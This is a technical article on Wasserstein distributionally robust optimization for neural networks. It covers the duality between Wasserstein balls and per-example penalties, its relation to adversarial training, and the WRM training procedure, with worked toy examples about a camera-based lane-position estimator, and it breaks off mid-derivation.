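# Wasserstein distributional robustness: from adversarial training to certificates for perception components

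## Average loss, worst-case loss and the Wasserstein ball between them

Wasserstein distributional robustness trains and evaluates a model against every data distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution, usually the training data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into another. The approach belongs to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the largest expected loss over a set of distributions. Its main attraction in deep learning is an upper bound on a model's average loss that still holds when the data change by a limited amount.

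A neural network in a vehicle might estimate, from each forward-camera image, how many metres the vehicle is from the centre of its lane. The image is the input $x$, the true offset is the label $y$, and the pair $z=(x,y)$ is one example. A loss $\ell(\theta;z)$ measures how wrong the network with parameters $\theta$ is on that example. It could be the squared error, or it could be 1 if the estimate is off by more than half a metre and 0 otherwise.

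### Two ways to train the estimator

Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta;Z)],$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution that generates the data. Nobody knows $P_0$, so in practice training minimizes the average loss over the recorded examples (empirical risk minimization). A low value promises good average performance on new images from the same distribution, with a discount. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show why: the minimum over a sample is, on average, no higher than the best loss attainable under the true distribution, while the true loss of the chosen model is never lower than that best loss. So the training figure tends to flatter the model.

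A low expected loss also does not guarantee a low loss on any particular image. The mean absolute error can be two centimetres even if one image in 250 has a five-metre error.

Adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss, starts from the finding that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

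$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(\theta;(X+u,\,Y))\Big].$$

Adversarial training changes every image by at most $\epsilon$ in whichever way increases the loss most, then adjusts the network to the changed images. A low worst-case loss is a stronger guarantee than a low average loss, because if it is nearly zero, no change within the limit fools the network, whichever attack produces it.

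The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, so it was far from meeting the condition of vanishing loss. They also only approximate the inner maximum, by climbing the gradient from random starting points. For five test images they restarted the climb 100,000 times each and found final losses close together. This is good evidence that gradient methods are unlikely to find much worse perturbations, though they concede that isolated higher peaks may exist. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common piecewise-linear units. A measured adversarial loss is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and a safety case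 needs an upper bound.

### The cost of moving probability mass

Suppose one number, the amount of glare, describes an image completely. The recorded data are three images with glare 0, 10 and 20, each with probability one third, and the vehicle was at the lane centre in all three. A second distribution has glare 0, 10 and 23 with the same probabilities. How far apart are the two distributions?

A coupling is a plan for turning one distribution into the other. Formally, it is a joint distribution over pairs of old and new points whose marginals are the old and new distributions. The transport cost $c$ of moving one point to another is, in this example, the squared distance between them. The obvious plan leaves 0 and 10 alone and moves 20 to 23, so its average transport cost is $(0+0+9)/3=3$. Another valid plan sends 0 to 10, 10 to 0 and 20 to 23, for an average of $(100+100+9)/3\approx 70$.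 The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average transport cost of any plan, here 3. Kuhn and colleagues, in the 2019 tutorial, compare it to the least work needed to reshape one pile of dirt into another.

As a formula, the definition that Sinha and colleagues use takes the lowest average cost over every coupling $M$ of $P$ and $Q$, where $M$ supplies the pairs of old and new points $(Z,Z')$:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim M}\big[c(Z,Z')\big].$$

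The Wasserstein ball around $P_0$ is the set of all distributions $P$ with $W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho$. The budget $\rho$ limits the average transport cost. When the cost is squared distance, $\rho$ is an average of squares, and its square root $\epsilon=\sqrt\rho$, the radius, is in units of distance again. In the glare example a budget of 3 is a radius of about 1.73. (Mixing up the two is an easy way to misread a published certificate by a large factor.)

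Powers other than the square give a family of distances. For a distance $d$ between examples and an order $p\ge1$,

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim M}\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

and order infinity replaces the average with the largest single move that the plan makes. A ball of order $p$ and radius $\epsilon$ therefore allows an average $p$-th power of at most $\epsilon^p$. The two glare distributions lie 1 apart at order 1, 1.73 apart at order 2 and 3 apart at order infinity.

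The order of the Wasserstein distance determines how moves combine across images, while the norm determines how changes combine across the pixels of one image. Notation varies in the literature, and the $p$ in Sinha and colleagues' cost function denotes the norm, not the order. On a grey image of 10,000 pixels scaled from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the image the same Euclidean distance as turning one pixel from black to white.

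The order-1 ball already gives a crude certificate. If the loss never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, then its average under any distribution in the order-1 ball of radius $\epsilon$ differs from its average at the center by at most $L\epsilon$, as the 2019 tutorial derives from a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein. But $L$ has to bound the loss's rate of change over the whole input space, which usually makes the certificate too loose to be useful for a deep network.

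### Labels, and images that nobody recorded

An adversary who could change labels would have an easy job: keep the image and declare that the vehicle was somewhere else. The usual remedy is a label-preserving cost,

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\|^2 & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Sinha and colleagues point out that the same technique can confine changes to part of the image by making the transport cost infinite for any change outside it. For the estimator, this could model a smudge on one corner of the lens.

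Because the distance between examples with different labels is infinite, every distribution in the ball has the same distribution of labels as the reference. This restriction matters more for a position estimator than for a classifier. Images may get darker or blurrier, but the vehicle is at each offset just as often as before, so the ball excludes a road on which it drifts wider than in the data. The label also stays the same when a perturbation is large enough to shift the lane markings in the image, so the estimator incurs a loss for reading the new image correctly. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that regression tasks need a different distance when the label is sensitive to the perturbation. One could assign a finite distance to each metre of change in position, but would then have to justify the value chosen.

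The Wasserstein ball includes distributions that give weight to images nobody recorded. A ball defined by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another standard measure of difference between distributions, does not. The KL divergence of $Q$ from $P_0$ is the average, under $Q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives weight to a point that has none under $P_0$. A KL ball around three recorded images therefore holds only reweightings of those three. Doubling the weight of the glare-20 image and halving the other two gives a divergence of 0.23. Changing that image's glare to 20.001 instead makes the divergence infinite, while the Wasserstein distance stays close to zero. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a Wasserstein ball "allows (in a sense) robustness to unseen data", and the hedge seems right, since the unseen images must still lie near recorded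 ones. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds close links between Wasserstein balls and adversarial training, but no comparably strong theoretical connection for the family of divergences that includes KL.

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, by Staib and Jegelka, expresses the hope that the ball around the recorded data also contains the true distribution. If the true distribution lies within $\epsilon_1$ of the data, then training at radius $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$ also protects against perturbations of size $\epsilon_2$ to the true distribution. For a camera, there are two obstacles. First, under a label-preserving cost, the distance between the data and the true distribution is infinite, because a finite list of recorded offsets never matches a continuous range of true ones. Second,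 even without labels, the 2019 tutorial shows that the order-1 distance between a distribution in $m$ dimensions and its closest $N$-point approximation can shrink no faster than $N^{-1/m}$. With 10,000 pixels, halving that bound takes $2^{10{,}000}$ times as many images. Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space, so the practical rate is presumably better, but not by enough to rely on. Sinha and colleagues instead bound the worst case over a ball around the unknown true distribution $P_0$.

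### Where the ball lies

Distributionally robust training replaces the expected loss with its largest value over the ball:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

Ordinary training and adversarial training are both special cases of this expression. When the budget is zero, the ball contains only $P_0$, so the expression is the ordinary expected loss. When the order is infinite, no mass can move farther than $\epsilon$, so the expression is the pointwise adversarial loss.

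That second identity needs mild conditions on the loss, because many definitions of adversarial risk ignore whether their quantities are well defined. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) supplies the conditions. If the loss is continuous in the image, as with an ordinary network and squared error, the two quantities agree, and a map that sends each image to one perturbed image attains the worst case.

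At finite orders, the Wasserstein ball limits only the average perturbation, so an adversary can perturb some images less and others more. Suppose the estimator in the glare example fails on every image with glare of 23 or more and works on the rest. With a radius of 2, the worst-case probability of failure is as follows.

| Order of the ball | What the radius of 2 limits | Worst-case probability of failure |
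|---|---|---|
| infinity | every move, to 2 | 0 |
| 4 | average fourth power, to 16 | 0.198 |
| 2 | average square, to 4 | 0.339 |
| 1 | average distance, to 2 | 0.410 |

At order infinity the glare-20 image can reach only 22, so nothing fails. At order 2, moving it to 23 uses 3 of the budget of 4. The remaining 1 is enough to move a small share of the glare-10 image's mass the full 13 units, which adds $1/169$ to the failure probability. The adversary moves the images nearest to failure first. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same calculation for real classifiers, where the hard part is finding each image's distance to its nearest failure.

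The table shows that, at equal radius, robustness to a limit on the average perturbation is more demanding than robustness to a limit on every input's perturbation, contrary to a common reading of the method. For any transport plan, the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the distances moved never decreases as $p$ increases, so every distribution within $\epsilon$ at order infinity is also within $\epsilon$ at every finite order. The balls therefore nest, with the order-infinity ball innermost. Staib and Jegelka prove directly that the worst-case loss over the order-$p$ ball is at least the pointwise adversarial loss. The map that sends each input to the worst point within $\epsilon$ of it moves nothing farther than $\epsilon$, so the average $p$-th power of the distances is at most $\epsilon^p$ and the resulting distribution lies in the ball. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function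 Transformation* (2018) contains the same result and describes pointwise robustness as the less stringent condition.

In their experiments on handwritten digits, Staib and Jegelka also let the training procedure assign each image its own share of the perturbation. As the order rose from 2 to 7, the shares gathered around the common limit of 0.1, as the theory predicts. (Which order gives better measured accuracy is a separate, empirical matter.)

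The Wasserstein ball sits between average loss and pointwise worst-case loss in the kind of constraint it imposes, but its own worst-case loss does not lie between the two. An upper bound over a finite-order ball also bounds the pointwise adversarial loss at the same radius, and the converse fails. Because the adversary is stronger, if a failing image with the right label exists at any finite distance, the worst-case failure probability is above zero for every positive budget, since a small amount of mass can always move that far. But with squared distance as the cost, at most a fraction $\rho/\delta^2$ of the mass can move $\delta$ or farther.

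The misreading probably persists because people compare certificates at different radii. An order-2 ball of radius 1 does not contain the distribution in which every image has moved by 2, so a certificate for that ball does not cover a pointwise limit of 2. Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness, and a finite-order certificate at those radii may well cover less than a larger pointwise limit does.

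### Origins

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the general idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early work likewise used sets of distributions defined by a few moments, which include highly implausible distributions. Later work used balls around the distribution of the observed data, with a radius that can shrink as data accumulate. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) were among the first papers to define these balls with the Wasserstein distance for continuous data. Such problems could be solved exactly as regularized training only for a limited class of convex losses, which excludes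 neural networks.

Two groups applied Wasserstein robustness to deep learning in parallel in 2017. Staib and Jegelka proved that adversarial training is the order-infinity case and kept the fixed budget during training. Later work, such as *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), still starts from that observation. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (ICLR 2018) used a duality theorem to replace the fixed budget during training with a penalty on each example.

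## Turning a ball of distributions into a penalty on each example

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so we can't find the worst expected loss by checking each one. Duality reduces this search to a separate maximization for each recorded example and a minimization over a single number, the penalty $\gamma$. The results below hold for a fixed network with parameters $\theta$.

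The robust surrogate of an example $z_0$ is

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\ \{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

Starting from the recorded image, an adversary chooses the image that maximizes the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost of moving there. The surrogate is this maximum value. Staying at the recorded image has zero transport cost, so the surrogate is never below the ordinary loss. A large $\gamma$ penalizes movement heavily and brings the surrogate down towards the ordinary loss.

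The first duality result concerns the ball. For every budget $\rho>0$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\ \big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\big\}.$$

The second drops the budget and charges the adversary for distance instead. For a fixed $\gamma$,

$$\sup_{P}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\gamma W_c(P,P_0)\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)].$$

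The only distribution left on the right-hand sides is the reference. If the reference is a list of recorded images, the expectation is an average over that list. (The same formulas hold around the unknown true distribution, but a finite sample then gives only an estimate of the average.)

### The easy half, and what a certificate needs from it

One direction takes three lines, which Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give in a slightly more general form. Let $P$ be any distribution in the ball, and let $M$ be a coupling of $P$ with $P_0$ whose average transport cost is at most $\rho$. Write $(Z,Z_0)$ for a pair drawn from it. The surrogate is a supremum, so every pair satisfies

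$$\ell(\theta;Z)\le\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)+\gamma\,c(Z,Z_0).$$

Averaging over $M$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\le\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_M[c(Z,Z_0)]\le\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)]+\gamma\rho.$$

This is true for every $P$ in the ball and every $\gamma\ge0$, so the worst case is at most the minimum over $\gamma$.

A certificate needs only this half, because any $\gamma$ gives a valid upper bound, although a poor choice makes it looser. But the proof requires the actual supremum in the surrogate. If a search stops at a lower local maximum, it underestimates the surrogate, and the result may not be an upper bound.

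### The hard half

The other direction is that the best $\gamma$ leaves no gap. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) prove this in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* by treating the worst-case loss as a function of the budget. The function is nondecreasing because a larger ball contains more distributions. It is also concave, because an even mixture of two distributions with transport costs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ has a transport cost of at most the average of the two, and its loss is the average of their losses.

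A concave curve is the minimum of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope $\gamma$ meets the vertical axis at the largest value of worst-case loss minus $\gamma$ times budget, which is the value of the penalized problem in the second formula. Adding $\gamma\rho$ and minimizing over $\gamma$ recovers the curve. At the optimum, $\gamma$ is the extra worst-case loss per unit of extra budget.

The last step is to show that the penalized problem equals the average surrogate. In the penalized problem, the adversary picks a joint distribution of old and new images, while in the surrogate it picks the best new image separately for each old one. The two agree if the separate choices can be combined into a valid distribution. This is a measurability condition, which Zhang and colleagues call the interchangeability principle. They show that the duality formula holds at every positive budget if and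 only if this condition holds. It always holds for a finite list of recorded images, and for Borel distributions on any complete, separable metric space, including pixel space.

Earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions. The 2015 paper by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assumed an empirical reference distribution and a loss made of concave pieces, which rules out most networks. Blanchet and Murthy allow any reference distribution, with a lower semicontinuous cost and an upper semicontinuous loss. Their loss may jump, for example from 0 to 1 when the error in the lane estimate reaches half a metre, as long as it equals 1 at exactly half a metre. Zhang and colleagues also allow infinite costs, so the label-preserving cost needs no separate treatment.

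The formula has two oddities that can matter in practice.

- It can fail at a budget of exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues put all the reference mass at the point 0 and give it a loss of 0, with a loss of 1 everywhere else. The worst case is then 1 for every positive budget, since a tiny step is enough, but 0 for a budget of zero. The right-hand side equals 1 throughout.
- Both sides are infinite if the loss grows faster than the transport cost. Take squared error and an order-1 ball of radius $\epsilon$. Moving a mass of $\epsilon/D$ over a distance $D$ spends the whole budget and adds a loss of roughly $\epsilon D$, which has no limit as $D$ grows. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* defines a growth rate of the loss relative to the cost, and the surrogate is infinite for every $\gamma$ below it. Camera pixels have a bounded range, so the problem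 disappears for images if the adversary has to respect that range.

### Where each image goes, and what that costs

The worst-case map sends each example to the point where its surrogate is attained:

$$T_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\arg\max_z\ \{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

The achieved budget is the average transport cost that the map spends,

$$\hat\rho(\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[c(T_\gamma(\theta;Z),Z)\big].$$

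If a maximizer exists for every example, the surrogate equals the loss at the destination minus $\gamma$ times the cost of getting there. Averaging and rearranging,

$$\gamma\hat\rho(\gamma)+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\ell(\theta;T_\gamma(\theta;Z))\big].$$

The left side is the upper bound for a ball of budget $\hat\rho(\gamma)$. The right side is the expected loss under the distribution of the moved images. The map that moves them is a transport plan with average cost $\hat\rho(\gamma)$, so this distribution lies in the ball. Because a distribution in the ball attains the upper bound, the bound is exact. This proves the hard half for every budget that some $\gamma$ achieves, and it explains why the certificate of Sinha and colleagues is tightest at the achieved budget.

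### Two data points worked in full

Let the loss be $z^2$ and let the reference distribution put probability one half on each of $0$ and $\sqrt2\approx1.414$. The average loss is $(0+2)/2=1$. The transport cost is squared distance and the budget is $\rho=0.04$, which corresponds to a radius of 0.2.

For a given $\gamma$ the adversary maximizes $z^2-\gamma(z-z_0)^2$. If $\gamma\le1$ and $z_0\neq0$ this grows without limit. If $\gamma>1$ the derivative vanishes where $z=\gamma(z-z_0)$, so

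$$T_\gamma(z_0)=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\,z_0,\qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0)=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\,z_0^2.$$

The average of $z_0^2$ is 1, so the bound to minimize is $0.04\gamma+\gamma/(\gamma-1)$. Its derivative is $0.04-1/(\gamma-1)^2$, which is zero at $\gamma=6$. The bound is then $0.24+1.2=1.44$, and the map is $z\mapsto1.2z$. As a check, the map leaves 0 fixed and moves $\sqrt2$ by 0.283, so the average squared distance moved is $0.08/2=0.04$. The average loss after the move is $(0+2.88)/2=1.44$.

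A pointwise attack with a limit of 0.2 does worse, although it also has an average squared move of 0.04:

| Attack | 0 goes to | 1.414 goes to | Average squared move | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.414 | 0 | 1 |
| pointwise, limit 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.614 | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| distributional, budget 0.04 | 0 | 1.697 | 0.04 | 1.44 |

The pointwise attack moves both points by the same distance, although a squared move of 0.04 at 0 raises the loss by only 0.04. With a penalty of 6 per unit of squared distance, that move would be penalized by 0.24, so the distributional adversary leaves the point at 0 in place and moves only the point where the loss is steep.

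### The budget comes out at the end

The example started with a budget and derived $\gamma$ from it. Sinha and colleagues instead fix $\gamma$ and then determine how much robustness it provides. The same two data points illustrate other choices of $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Worst-case map | Achieved budget | Worst-case loss at the achieved budget | Bound for a budget of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2z$ | 1 | 4 | 2.08 |
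| 3 | $1.5z$ | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.62 |
| 6 | $1.2z$ | 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 11 | $1.1z$ | 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.54 |

Every entry in the last column is a valid certificate for the ball of budget 0.04, but only the entry at $\gamma=6$ is exact, because the achieved budget equals 0.04 only there.

$\gamma$ alone does not determine the achieved budget, which also depends on the data and the shape of the loss. If the second point were at $2\sqrt2$, the same $\gamma=6$ would give a budget of 0.16. Training changes the network, and with it the loss, so the budget drifts even if $\gamma$ stays fixed.

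For a fixed network, a one-dimensional search over $\gamma$ can meet a prescribed budget $\rho$. The quantity $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]$ is convex in $\gamma$, and where the map is unique its derivative is $\rho-\hat\rho(\gamma)$. The achieved budget $\hat\rho(\gamma)$ never increases with $\gamma$, so the search raises $\gamma$ when $\hat\rho(\gamma)$ is above $\rho$ and lowers it when $\hat\rho(\gamma)$ is below. Blanchet and Murthy show that a worst-case distribution uses the whole budget whenever the optimal $\gamma$ is positive. If the optimal $\gamma$ is zero, the budget is large enough to move every example to the highest possible loss.

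The search over $\gamma$ can also skip the target budget. The three glare images from before are at 0, 10 and 20. If the estimator fails at 23 or more, and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the surrogate is $\max\{0,\ 1-\gamma\,c(z_0,A)\}$, where $c(z_0,A)$ is the lowest cost of reaching the failure set $A$. An image moves only if its cost is below $1/\gamma$, and the three costs are 529, 169 and 9. As $\gamma$ falls, the achieved budget goes from 0 straight to 3 and then to about 59, so no single map from the search has a budget of 4.

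At $\gamma=1/169$ the glare-10 image breaks even between moving and staying, so the adversary can split it and send about 1.8% of its mass to failure. That uses up the remaining budget. The bound at this $\gamma$ is

$$\frac{4}{169}+\frac13\Big(1-\frac{9}{169}\Big)\approx0.339,$$

the same worst-case failure probability as the direct calculation gave earlier. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* proves the general pattern: with $N$ recorded examples, if a worst-case distribution exists at all, there is one on at most $N+1$ points, in which at most one example splits.

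If the data are spread smoothly enough that no split arises, Blanchet and Murthy show that the worst-case failure probability equals the probability under the original distribution that an example lies within cost $1/\gamma$ of failure, where $\gamma$ takes its optimal value. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test. The failure probability stays at or below $\beta$ throughout the ball if and only if making the fraction $\beta$ of the mass nearest to failure fail would cost at least the whole budget. For the glare images and $\beta=1/3$, that cost is 3, so a budget of 4 fails the test.

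### Order infinity gives back adversarial training

Duality also recovers the match between the order-infinity ball and ordinary adversarial training, through an unusual transport cost. Let moving an image be free up to a distance of $\epsilon$ and infinitely expensive beyond it. Any finite budget then forces every move to stay within $\epsilon$. The surrogate is the largest loss within $\epsilon$ of the recorded image, whatever $\gamma$ is. So the cheapest choice is $\gamma=0$, the term $\gamma\rho$ vanishes, and the worst case is the pointwise adversarial loss. (Zhang and colleagues use the convention that zero times infinity is infinity, which keeps the long moves forbidden at $\gamma=0$.)

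Zhang and colleagues prove the order-infinity identity directly for a continuous cost on a complete, separable space. They also show that the identity can fail without continuity, though ordinary distances between images do not cause this problem. Their counterexample uses an artificial distance on the unit square. Mass spread along the left edge can reach the right edge at a distance of 101, but only as the limit of plans that each move mass slightly farther. The ball of radius 101 therefore contains the distribution on the right edge, although no single point can get there within 101, and the two sides of the identity equal 1 and 0.

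### When the inner maximization is easy

Everything above assumes that we can compute the surrogate. For a general network, this means finding the maximum of a function with many peaks. The penalty helps because subtracting a steep enough bowl-shaped function leaves a single peak.

Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most $L$ in any direction. The squared distance $\|z-z_0\|^2$ curves upwards at a rate of exactly 2. So the function $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2$ has curvature at most $L-2\gamma$, and if

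$$\gamma>\frac L2$$

it is strongly concave with constant $2\gamma-L$. It has one peak, and gradient ascent from the recorded image closes in on it at a geometric rate.

Sinha and colleagues state the threshold as $\gamma\ge L$ for a cost that is 1-strongly convex, such as half the squared distance. Their experiments use the full squared distance, which is 2-strongly convex, so the equivalent threshold is $L/2$. In the two-point example $L=2$, so the full squared distance needs $\gamma>1$, which matches the calculation. With half the squared distance, the same problem has a budget of 0.02, an optimal $\gamma$ of 12 and a threshold of 2. Values of $\gamma$ from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same cost.

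Strong concavity also makes the worst-case distribution unique, by a result of Blanchet and Murthy, and shows where the budget goes. At an interior peak the gradient of the loss equals $2\gamma$ times the move, so an image moves by

$$\|T_\gamma(z_0)-z_0\|=\frac{\|\nabla\ell(T_\gamma(z_0))\|}{2\gamma}\le\frac{\|\nabla\ell(z_0)\|}{2\gamma-L}.$$

Images on steep parts of the loss travel far and images on flat parts hardly move.

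The condition can fail in two ways for real networks. First, the gradient of a ReLU network jumps, so no finite $L$ exists and no $\gamma$ is large enough. Sinha and colleagues instead use exponential linear units (ELUs), which are smooth. Second, even with a smooth network, $\gamma$ may be too small for some examples. For their digit classifier, they set $\gamma$ to 0.04 times the average norm of an image, about 0.37, and report that the inner problem is strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, ascent may miss the global maximum and the surrogate may come out too low.

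They suggest checking the condition approximately, by computing the matrix of second derivatives at each training image. That tests the curvature at the recorded image and says little about the path from there to $T_\gamma(z_0)$. A proven bound on $L$ for the whole input space would settle the matter, but the sharpest bend anywhere sets $L$, and the $\gamma$ it demands may leave almost no budget on the flatter parts where most images lie. (The two-point example hides this trade-off. Its loss curves equally everywhere, so values of $\gamma$ above 1 reach every budget.)

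### The link to regularization

For a linear loss $\ell(z)=a\cdot z+b$ the whole calculation fits in a line or two. With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, the surrogate is $\ell(z_0)+\|a\|^2/(4\gamma)$. Minimizing $\gamma\epsilon^2+\|a\|^2/(4\gamma)$ gives $\gamma=\|a\|/(2\epsilon)$, and the worst case over the ball is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(Z)]+\epsilon\,\|a\|.$$

The worst case over the ball adds the slope times the radius to the average loss. Every example moves by $\epsilon$ in the same direction, so the pointwise and distributional attacks are the same here. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* shows that other norms work the same way, with the dual norm of the slope in place of $\|a\|$. The dual norm is the largest value of $a\cdot u$ over all moves $u$ of length at most 1. If the distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the dual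 norm is the sum of the absolute slopes, and training against the ball is ordinary training plus a familiar penalty on large coefficients.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, work out how much of this survives when the prediction is linear but the loss is squared error. They use a label-preserving cost and any order $p$ from 2 to infinity, because below 2 the worst case is infinite. For coefficients $\beta$ and $n$ examples the worst-case loss is exactly

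$$\sup_{t_i\ge0,\ \frac1n\sum_i t_i^p\le\epsilon^p}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|x_i\cdot\beta-y_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2,$$

where $\|\beta\|_*$ is the dual norm. Each $t_i$ is the distance that example $i$ moves, and the examples share one limit.

At order infinity every $t_i$ equals $\epsilon$, which is adversarial training. At order 2 the supremum has a closed form,

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i(x_i\cdot\beta-y_i)^2}+\epsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

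Minimizing this is the same as minimizing the expression inside the outer brackets. With the largest-coordinate distance, that expression is the objective of the square-root Lasso, a standard method for regression with few relevant inputs. The two-point example is the case $\|\beta\|_*=1$ with errors of 0 and $\sqrt2$. The formula gives 1.44 at order 2 and about 1.32 at order infinity, as before, and about 1.37 at order 4.

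In regression, the link has a practical benefit. Stefansson and colleagues prove that a suitable radius does not depend on how noisy the labels are, because the size of the noise cancels out of their condition on $\epsilon$. With that radius, Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, the error on the training inputs shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ for every order. The radius must be moderate, since the best coefficients are all zero when it is large.

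The exact formula requires a linear prediction, because then a move of length $t$ can change the prediction by up to $t\|\beta\|_*$ wherever the example starts. For a deep network, that change depends on the starting image, so the formula becomes an approximation for small radii. At order 2, the worst case is roughly the average loss plus $\epsilon$ times the root mean square of the input gradient's norm. For a pointwise attack, the mean replaces the root mean square. In the two-point example, these approximations give 1.40 and 1.28, each 0.04 below the exact value. They explain why robust training tends to flatten the loss around the data, but they cannot serve as certificates because they can underestimate the worst case.

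## Training a model with the penalty

With $\gamma$ fixed, robust training is ordinary training with a search before each weight update. Sinha and colleagues give the procedure, which later papers call WRM (Wasserstein risk minimization). Each update has three steps.

1. Draw an example $z_0$, or a batch of them, from the training data.
2. Start at $z_0$ and climb the gradient of $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ with respect to $z$. The end point $\hat z$ approximates the worst-case map $T_\gamma(\theta;z_0)$.
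3. Take a small step in the weights that lowers the loss at $\hat z$: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;\hat z)$.

For the lane estimator, the search alters the camera image but not the recorded offset, and the weight update then trains the network to predict that offset from the altered image. Pointwise adversarial training works the same way, except that it clips each altered image to keep it within a fixed distance of the original. WRM doesn't need clipping because the penalty pulls each image back toward the original.

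### Why the gradient at the perturbed image is the right one

The weights affect the surrogate directly, through the loss, and indirectly, because the worst image moves when the weights change. If $z^*$ is the worst image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;z^*)+\Big(\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)\big]_{z=z^*}.$$

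At an interior maximum $z^*$, the gradient of the penalized loss with respect to $z$ is zero, so the change in $z^*$ as $\theta$ changes contributes nothing to the weight gradient. The penalty does not contain $\theta$, so only the ordinary weight gradient of the loss at $z^*$ remains.

The two-point example confirms this if we give the loss a weight, $\ell(\theta;z)=\theta z^2$. The worst-case map is $z^*=\gamma z_0/(\gamma-\theta)$ and the surrogate is $\theta\gamma z_0^2/(\gamma-\theta)$. The surrogate's derivative in $\theta$ is $\gamma^2z_0^2/(\gamma-\theta)^2=(z^*)^2$, which is the loss gradient at $z^*$. At $\theta=1$, $\gamma=6$ and $z_0=\sqrt2$, this gradient is 2.88, compared with 2 at the recorded point.

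Sinha and colleagues' lemma for this step assumes strong concavity in $z$. Without it, two maxima can be equally high, so the worst image can jump from one to the other as the weights change, and the surrogate may not be differentiable at the point where it jumps.

In practice the search stops early. Suppose it ends at a value $h$ below the peak, and let $\mu=2\gamma-L$ be the strong concavity constant for squared distance. Then $\hat z$ lies within $\sqrt{2h/\mu}$ of $z^*$. If the weight gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the input, its squared error is at most $2K^2h/\mu$. The convergence theorem carries this term through to the end of training:

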